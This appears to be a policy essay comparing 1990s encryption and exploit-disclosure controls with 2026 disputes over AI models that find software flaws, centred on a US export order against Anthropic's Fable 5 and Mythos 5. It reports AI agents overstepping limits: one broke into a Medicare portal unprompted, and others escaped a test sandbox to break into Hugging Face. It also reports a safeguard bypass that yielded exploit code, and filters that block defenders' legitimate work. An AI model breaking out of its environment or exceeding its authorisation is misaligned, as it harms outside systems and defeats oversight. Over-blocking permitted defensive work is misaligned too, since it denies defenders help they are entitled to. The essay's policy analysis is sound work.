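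Suppose a researcher in Boston had found the flaw in Ferry, the invented file-transfer program, whose maker is in Portugal. Under the rules that the US Commerce Department proposed in May 2015, she could have needed a licence to explain her exploit privately to the maker (coordinated disclosure). She could have posted the same explanation online (full disclosure) without a licence, because the controls exempted published information.

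The proposal drew more than 260 public comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences. Security teams often include people of several nationalities, so under the deemed-export rule a meeting in California about a live attack could have required a licence. In 2015, HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers show new exploits to software makers, because it was unsure about Japan's version of the controls. Commerce never issued the proposal as a final rule, and in 2016 the administration agreed to renegotiate the entries themselves.

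Katie Moussouris of the security firm Luta Security served on the American group of technical experts that renegotiated the controls. In the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she recalls that the original wording threatened "catastrophic delays for defenders" and that correcting it took years. In December 2017 the members exempted coordinated disclosure and incident response (the exchange of information needed to deal with an attack) from the controls on technology, so the researcher in Boston could now write to Ferry's maker.

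The United States did not issue its own rule until October 2021, eight years after the 2013 controls, and it took effect the following March. The rule requires licences, with a broad exception for sales to most countries. The exception mostly excludes government customers in countries such as China and Russia, and it excludes any sale in which the exporter has reason to know that the customer will break into systems without authorisation. This rule is much closer to the purpose of those 2013 controls.

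### Did the controls restrain spyware sellers?

Export controls worked only where a government wanted them to. Italy had licensed Hacking Team to export its hacking software to dozens of countries. In July 2015, an intruder published the company's internal files, which showed that its customers included Sudan and Ethiopia. Italian officials had the power to stop these sales under the controls, but for a long time they didn't use it. Italy withdrew the broad licence in 2016.

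The best evidence that the controls worked is the case of FinFisher, a German spyware company. Germany said it had issued no licence for the company's spyware since 2015, but in 2019 human rights groups complained to prosecutors that it had turned up in Turkey. Police searched the company's offices in 2020, it went into insolvency in 2022, and Munich prosecutors charged four former managers with illegal exports in 2023. Without the control, prosecutors could not have brought those charges. But the Israeli firm NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware with licences from Israel's defence ministry, and some of the governments that bought it used it against journalists. Hungary has admitted buying Pegasus. Israel is not a member of Wassenaar, although it follows the Wassenaar control list.

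Under this kind of licensing, governments approve customers according to their own foreign policy, and some see a spyware sale as a diplomatic favour. The controls harmed defenders mainly because the people who understood vulnerability reports had not checked the wording in time.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Fable 5 was for the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each exchange and blocked requests that looked like dangerous hacking.

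Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, says the letter forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

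Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. The order applied by nationality rather than location. It barred a Canadian nurse in Chicago, for example, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have satisfied it. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the letter threatened criminal as well as civil penalties.

The letter's stated reason was a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Officials gave the press a more specific reason, which was that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former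 White House AI adviser, said that the method gave users the workings of a cyber weapon, and that the administration imposed the control reluctantly after Anthropic refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the concerns, Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

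An earlier dispute concerned who was using Mythos. *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the administration had considered export controls after reviewing a list of 111 organisations with early access. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* identifies the company that worried officials. SK Telecom earned only about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and had seven employees there, but its parent group has large Chinese interests. Anthropic revoked SK Telecom's access as soon as the White House asked, and nobody threatened export controls at that point. This dispute is closer to the letter's stated reason than the Amazon report is, because it concerned foreigners with access to the stronger model, while the Amazon report concerned a weakness that Americans could use too.

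### Anthropic's reply and the open letter

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same evening, called the method narrow. The company said the method had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any trick. It argued that applying such a standard to every company would stop nearly all new models, because nobody can yet build safeguards that never fail. Anthropic's later tests supported its view of the Amazon report. It gave the one exploit demonstration to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight reproduced it.

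The accused company ran those tests itself. The best outside support comes from Moussouris, who read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert to have done so. She found that the paper described work defenders do every day, and that blocking this work would make the model worse at repairing software. The administration has published no technical evidence for the more serious view, so its case is weak.

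More than 80 security specialists, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos led the effort and that the signers thought the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the paper, so the number of signatures is weak evidence about what it contained, though the signers could speak with more authority about losing a tool they used.

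### Was access to the models an export?

Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, examined the order in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* three days after it arrived, before its text was public. He explained that Commerce may privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has often sent chip makers such "is-informed" letters about particular Chinese customers, and later turned some of them into public rules. Egan therefore thought the type of letter was not new but its breadth was unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world and a product that had needed no licence the day before. He also couldn't see why the government had singled out one company. He wrote that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing the threat, the steps that would remove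 it and how likely similar orders were for other models.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds for the published text. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence in listed countries such as China and Russia. That regulation fits the stated fear, but it is an odd basis for keeping the models from Canadians, since Canada is not a listed country.

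Both grounds also require an export. A person who uses Fable 5 sends it a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on computers that Anthropic controls. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

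The government could answer that a rival can copy a model through its answers. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to reverse engineering software. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, yet under the regulations, giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make a conversation with a model subject to control. This is a good argument from the text of the rules but less convincing as policy. American agencies have since accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale.

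Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to Commerce and called its authority plausible. He thought a control on the weights would be the easiest to defend, but it would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the safeguards. Commerce could also argue for a control on particular dangerous answers, because the law covers information needed to develop controlled items. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the fact in dispute.

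In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the office of Representative Sam Liccardo, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also asked whether the department had carried out the consultation the 2018 law requires, whether other models had the same ability, and what would get the order lifted. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which removed most of what Legion had asked the court to stop. In Bernstein's case, too, the government changed the rule before the judges had finished.

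### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Anthropic's foreign staff could use it again too. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

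- detect and deal with security risks without waiting to be told
- work with the government on protocols for these and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lawyers at the firm Spencer Fane point out that his letter set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. They also note that the executive order behind Gold Eagle, signed ten days before the shutdown, had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

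### What it achieved

The order completely cut off foreign spies' access to the models on the first evening, but it did almost nothing to deny them the ability that had prompted it. A Chinese intelligence officer who lost Fable 5 could do the same work with Kimi K2.7. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues mainly that the order was hard to sustain while comparable tools remained available elsewhere. Under the 2018 law, officials identifying an emerging technology for control must consider whether other countries are developing it and whether a control would limit its spread. Cremean (2026) had applied those tests to AI in a law review article and expected marginal benefits at best.

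Nothing available abroad matched Mythos 5 itself in June, so the order could have denied a rival a capability it couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic had already restricted the model to vetted partners and had cut off the partner the White House objected to. Nobody has produced evidence that a foreign military service was using the model or was about to.

The order led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but admits that the new classifier interrupts more harmless programming work. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* notes that security professionals were complaining about blocked defensive work even before the change. Officials therefore closed a small gap but made the models somewhat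 less useful to the people they were meant to help.

The order's greatest effect was on Anthropic. By the end, the company had promised the government early access to new models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power. Some of this extended work it was already doing, and it would probably have agreed to some of the rest without an order. In October, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reported on an interview with Michael, a Pentagon official. If the aim is to keep labs in line, the order succeeded, but export law does not specify what a company must do to stay in line.

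Everyone who had built work around the models lost access to them for 18 days. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of ad hoc policy. Foreign users learned that the US government could take an American model away overnight. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to build its own models.

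### Where the comparison with encryption holds

Moussouris said the order made her feel like making T-shirts like those of the 1990s, when protesters wore encryption code on shirts labeled as munitions. The order closely resembles the 1990s encryption controls in several ways. Both restricted a tool that defenders needed, while foreigners could get much of what it offered from someone else. Both also affected people inside the United States, such as Junger's students and Anthropic's engineers. Each time, the government used export permission to bargain, asking for stored keys in 1996 and for cooperation on future releases in 2026.

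But Anthropic had less bargaining power. The encryption rules applied to a whole industry, which fought them together for years while still selling 40-bit products. The June order named only Anthropic and took away its newest products at once, while its competitors kept selling theirs.

Like an export-grade browser, Fable 5 is a deliberately limited version of a stronger product. But its limits run on Anthropic's computers, and the company replaced a classifier for all users at once within three weeks. Weak encryption was still causing security problems in 2015 because it was on millions of separate machines whose owners had no reason to look for it.

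The chief difference is that an export control can work on a model that people use through its developer's computers, because the developer can cut off access in an evening. The control on PGP never could work that way, because once a stranger in another country had a copy, no prosecutor in California could get it back. A mistaken order is also more damaging when access can be cut off. People with a copy of PGP kept it throughout the investigation of Zimmermann, whereas a security team in the middle of repairing its software lost access to Fable 5 with no warning.

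No such order can switch off an open-weight model, which people keep once they have downloaded it, as they kept PGP.

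## Which lessons from earlier cases hold for AI models?

People arguing over AI models cite PGP, SATAN and other cases as precedents. A precedent supports a conclusion only if the conditions that produced its outcome also hold for AI models.

### Does openness always win?

Joshua Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, draws on a long career in computer security to argue against locking up the strongest models. The argument has five premises:

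1. Defenders were losing long before AI. When a company hires testers to break into its network, they succeed alarmingly often.
2. Attackers already have enough ways in, so more zero-days would help them little. Otherwise breaches would have surged by now.
3. Defenders could gain far more, because a company might run a hundred AI agents for every human security engineer and finally clear its backlog of repairs.
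4. Building such agents takes a great deal of experiment, so students, hobbyists and ordinary security staff need the best models too.
5. People raised the same fears about encryption, Metasploit, fuzzers and Kali Linux (a free operating system that comes with hacking tools). Openness won each time because it was right.

Saxe concludes that developers and governments should keep models open unless evidence of harm appears, and promises to say so if it does.

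Pessimists Archive adds SATAN to the list and regrets that Mythos, unlike SATAN, is not available to all network administrators. But the site collects past panics about new technology, so it is unlikely to include warnings that came true. The post's sponsor, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, campaigns against restrictions on speech, including code. The post concedes that the internet never became as secure as SATAN's developers had hoped. In 1996, for instance, hackers defaced the CIA's website.

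Saxe's list has a similar weakness. He lists tools that stayed available and treats their survival as proof that they did more good than harm. Nobody has measured how many attacks there would have been without Metasploit. He also leaves out EternalBlue, whose leak led to WannaCry, and Mimikatz, which criminals used while Microsoft took years to repair Windows. With them included, the record of openness looks mixed.

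Encryption is also a poor match for AI models, because criminals can use it to hide but not to break into a hospital's network. The 1990s dispute over encryption still shows that controls can fail and can hurt the country that imposes them, but we can learn little from it about whether attack tools help defenders more than attackers.

Fuzzers are the best precedent of the earlier cases. Like an AI model, a fuzzer finds flaws that nobody knew about, and a company can run one on its own code before releasing it. Google does this with Chrome on a scale that few attackers could match. However, a fuzzer only reports a crash, and a person has to work out how to exploit it, whereas Mythos Preview also wrote the exploits.

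### What the missing surge shows

Saxe's claim about breaches is the only premise that can be checked against current data. If a shortage of zero-days had been holding attackers back, cheap zero-days should have led to a wave of break-ins. That reasoning works only if attackers had the models, but for most of 2026 developers restricted the strongest ones, and no downloadable model matched Mythos 5 on simulated attacks until November. The absence of such a wave over the summer therefore doesn't show whether the restrictions were unnecessary or effective.

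Google's monthly count of exploited vulnerabilities was about two thirds higher than in 2025, but its researchers did not attribute the increase to a surge in new zero-days. This supports Saxe's view of what attackers lack. Verizon's finding that most of the breaches it could trace did not start with an exploited vulnerability also supports that view.

Saxe accepts that many intrusions go unseen but thinks a surge would still have left visible signs. A case in Australia suggests that the signs can take months to appear. White reports in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* that an OpenAI agent researching health statistics broke into a government Medicare service on 18 June, without any human telling it to. The department responsible for the service learned of this by email on 10 September, twelve weeks later.

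The best-known incident of this kind happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena argue in Lawfare that the episode shows the need for stronger requirements to share information about such incidents. No criminal planned either break-in, so neither belongs in a count of successful attackers. But they show that a low count of AI-driven breaches is weak evidence that few occurred.

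Many others expect the surge to come, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) in *Computer Security Is About to Get a Lot Worse* (Quintin and McKinney, 2026) and the more than 100 signatories of an open letter described in CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats*. These are forecasts, and some come from companies that sell the defence. A letter from two senators, reported in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026), cites actual AI-powered intrusions in Japan, but these are too few to count as a surge.

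The premise about zero-days also weakens Saxe's conclusion. If attackers already have all the flaws they need, a hospital benefits from having someone to install patches, correct settings and investigate alarms, but gains little from learning about more flaws. That is a good reason to give defenders models that do this work, but a weaker reason to give everyone a model that writes exploits. However, the trouble with Fable 5's filters showed how hard it is to offer one ability without the other.

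### Can a fix follow?

The analogy between software flaws and AI models is older than Mythos. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, noted that both sides in the dispute over GPT-2 had used it. Two master's students at Brown University who rebuilt the model objected to OpenAI's staged release, and one of them pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them. A team at the University of Washington published Grover, a model that writes fake news, using the argument familiar from software security that defenders need to study the attack.

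Shevlane and Dafoe asked when publishing a piece of knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The benefit to defenders depends on the same two factors, and also on how many extra people will work on a solution once they know of the danger, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

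The answers to these questions are favorable for software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many machines install it automatically. By contrast, a newly designed virus may have no vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a flaw in master-key locks, published in 2003, that owners could fully remove only by replacing the system in every building. They thought much misuse of AI was closer to the virus and lock cases than to software flaws. For example, criminals had just used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and a software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They therefore tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

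A model that finds software flaws is hard to place in this framework because it is AI research, but most of its targets can be patched. The table applies the questions to Ferry, the invented file-transfer program.

| Question | Publishing one flaw in Ferry | Publishing a model that finds flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Only if someone rediscovers the flaw | When another developer publishes an equal model |
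| Can they use it? | Yes, if they can write an exploit | More of them can, because the model writes exploits |
| Would defenders get it anyway? | Ferry's maker might never find the flaw | Large firms can negotiate early access, but Ferry's maker probably cannot |
| Who works on a solution? | Ferry's programmers | The same programmers, with many more reports and the model's help |
| Does a solution exist? | Yes, a patch | A patch for most flaws, but no quick one for weak encryption |
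| Can it spread? | Hospitals install one update | Hospitals install many updates, and some old equipment gets none |

Shevlane and Dafoe's main reason for pessimism applies much less here than it did to GPT-2, because the weakness is in code rather than in human habits. But each flaw needs its own patch. Suppose a model finds 60 serious flaws in Ferry and the company can repair five a week. Half the flaws are still open after six weeks, and the last repair comes out after twelve. An attacker with the same model needs only one open flaw. Having the model write the patches would help only somewhat, since checking the reports often takes longer than writing the patches.

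A downloadable model most helps people who could not find such flaws themselves. A spy agency with its own experts gains less than a criminal gang that has never written an exploit, and Microsoft gains less than Ferry's 30-person maker. A wide release therefore helps both small attackers and small defenders. Whether the attackers or the defenders benefit more depends mostly on how quickly hospitals install the patches.

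Shevlane and Dafoe's framework fits 2026 badly in one respect. Researchers often defend publication by saying that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject that defense and want each researcher to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This makes sense where a few laboratories could follow a shared norm, because otherwise each can use the others as an excuse to publish. But no norm among American companies binds Moonshot. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, finds that the newest models' cyber abilities are in line with long-term trends, so rivals should reach them before long. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview could give defenders time, and it has to be judged by how they used that time.

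Aspen Digital, a policy group at the Aspen Institute, uses the analogy more optimistically. It recalls that coordinated disclosure grew out of painful experience and proposes a counterpart for AI models called Responsible Advanced Access. The comparison is helpful but incomplete. Someone who finds a flaw in Ferry knows which company to tell, but a developer choosing early users does not yet know whose code contains the flaws, so it has to guess who needs the model most. Coordinated disclosure also relies on a set date when secrecy ends, but Mythos Preview had no such date.

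### Should one company decide?

Schneier on Security argues against leaving the choice to Anthropic for three reasons. First, the public could not judge the company's decision in April, because Anthropic had published the model's successes but not how often it raised false alarms. Anthropic reported that its contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time, but only for a small sample of its findings. Second, Anthropic doesn't have experts in every kind of software. Models do best on code that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and probably worse on medical devices and industrial controllers. An attacker who knows those systems well could make up for the model's weakness there. Third, if Anthropic overlooks a flaw in a hospital's software, patients could be harmed by a choice they had no say in.

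The essay calls for independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and paid access for academics and civil society groups, but it does not conclude that everyone should have Mythos.

Anthropic's expansion of Glasswing in June partly addressed the point about expertise. The worry about false alarms has faded, since outside reviewers later confirmed nearly all the findings they checked. But some of the criticism still holds, because the public had to take the original decision on trust.

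Private decisions are less clearly a new problem. Farmer and Venema chose SATAN's release date, and Google chose Project Zero's 90-day disclosure deadline, but people who disliked those choices had alternatives. Someone who found a vulnerability and thought CERT was too slow could post it to Bugtraq the same day. In April 2026, nobody outside Anthropic could offer the excluded firms an equal model, so the company's choice mattered more than Farmer and Venema's had. The objection to leaving such decisions to a private company weakens as competitors catch up.

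The usual reply to calls for public rules is that governments have interests of their own. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, raised this point with a House subcommittee on behalf of EFF. Besides EternalBlue, the NSA kept an exploit called EpMe, which Chinese hackers later used. Guariglia argues that AI makes rediscovery more common, and that this now settles the question in favour of disclosure. Even Michael Daniel, who once ran the equities process, wants to move beyond it.

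A government that keeps flaws secret might want to delay a model that would expose them, or get it before anyone else. Outsiders would struggle to notice if it did either. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* criticises the administration's framework for reviewing the security risks of new models because only the participating companies may see the details. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* adds that companies can decline to take part. Replacing one company's private judgement with an unpublished, optional government review would not resolve Schneier on Security's complaint.

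Still, this reply is an argument against letting agencies that hoard flaws decide, not against public rules in general. An auditor can check a company's figures without being able to block a release. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes its tests of named models, including the attacks the models fail to complete. Requiring officials to publish their reasons would also help. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Kristoffersen, 2026) says that the word "cybersecurity" can replace an argument about hard policy choices. The order against Fable 5 is a good example, since officials never published the technical evidence behind it.

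### Do rules on AI fall on defenders?

Wassenaar's drafters meant to control spyware but nearly stopped researchers from reporting flaws. EFF wants lawmakers to avoid a similar mistake by starting from what has actually gone wrong. McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, blame the year's AI break-ins on large companies that neglected basic precautions while testing models on systems connected to the internet. The companies did not notice most of the incidents until long afterwards. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, argue that better isolation and monitoring could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face attack. They want new laws to close gaps in existing ones, so that AI companies cannot take unreasonable risks with the public's security.

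This approach would put the burden on the firms that caused the harm, whereas a law against models that can write exploits would affect every hospital that hires someone to test its defences. But rules for careful testing deal with accidents, and a criminal who downloads a model will not follow them. EFF relies on better defence against that danger. Guariglia asks the government to install patches promptly, keep accurate lists of its systems and retire software that nobody maintains. He also recommends programming languages that automatically prevent common memory mistakes, which he says cause at least 65% of vulnerabilities. EFF also asks companies to give money and staff to the open-source projects they depend on, according to *Personal protection and open source maintenance as AI speeds up vulnerability discovery* (2026).

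Disclose.io, a group that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI for drafting faults. Its August post, *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, found that none regulates researchers or makes them liable. The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, which in most of the bills include cyberattacks. None contains a safe harbour, a clause protecting good-faith security research that uses an AI model.

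The definitions differ in how they treat a tester whom a hospital hires to attack its copy of Ferry. Michigan's bill covers a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and does not mention permission. California's law covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which excludes a tester who directs each step but perhaps not one who starts an automated scan and leaves it unattended. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that also does damage, so it excludes a tester who stays within the hospital's permission.

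These laws address catastrophic harm rather than ordinary testing. Michigan's bill concerns events with more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and California's threshold is 50 casualties or the same sum. Disclose.io worries about an indirect effect on testers. A developer that must show it is reducing the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack has one more reason to block anything that looks like hacking, since its filters cannot easily distinguish testing from an attack. The post presents this as an inference.

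The evidence for it is thin so far. In July, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate the break-in with commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked them, so they used an open-weight model on their own computers. But most of the state measures did not yet exist, so the developers had set those filters for their own reasons. Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* cites the same episode as proof that voluntary industry schemes cannot replace government rules. Both can be true, and together they suggest that new rules should specify what developers may leave unblocked.

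Existing law gives researchers little protection. New America's *Cybersecurity Research Should Not Be A Crime* traces their fear of prosecution largely to two federal laws, one against computer break-ins and the other against getting around copyright protection. The Justice Department tells prosecutors to decline cases over good-faith research, but defendants have no legal right to rely on that policy. The copyright law has an exemption, but it is no defence under other laws. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, has a safe harbour that, according to CyberScoop, protects people who test AI systems but not those who use AI to test something else.

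Disclose.io proposes to copy Connecticut's wording on authorisation and to add one sentence stating that nothing in the law requires developers to restrict good-faith research on systems the user may test. It also wants developers to publish what an independent researcher must do to count as "vetted". These requests are modest and much easier to meet before a bill passes than after. Wassenaar's members, for example, needed four years to exempt vulnerability reports. The added sentence would not protect everyone whose work proved useful in the past, such as Farmer, who had nobody's permission for his 1996 survey.

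### Many flaws, hosted models and downloads

Rules about vulnerabilities mostly deal with one flaw at a time. A disclosure deadline starts when a flaw is reported, and the equities board votes on a particular flaw. A developer that releases a model makes a single decision about flaws that nobody has found yet. SATAN checked for a fixed set of flaws, so IBM could list the patches its customers needed. No company can make such a list for a model, because the results depend on the code its users choose, the software they build around it and the computing power they can afford. A test before release can measure how good the model is at finding flaws, but it cannot identify what Ferry's maker needs to repair.

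When Farmer said that controlled dissemination doesn't work, he was talking about a program that a thief could keep. If wider access to a hosted model turns out badly, the developer can restrict access again, although an attacker will still know about any flaws the model has already found. Gradual release therefore makes more sense for a hosted model than it did for SATAN, but the June order showed that such control can also harm defenders.

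Some proposed rules assume that developers can always shut down their models. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes a bipartisan House bill, introduced after the Hugging Face attack, that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down immediately. OpenAI could do that with a model on its own servers, but Moonshot cannot shut down the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that other people have downloaded.

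The lessons of PGP and Metasploit apply almost unchanged to downloaded models, except that the danger may last longer. A published exploit becomes less useful as people install the patch, but people can use a published model to search the patched version for other vulnerabilities. Any check on such a model therefore has to happen before its weights are public. But Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the American review framework covers the most capable closed models and leaves out open ones. The US government could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing, but testing open models would at least help software makers learn what attackers can now find and which code to search first.
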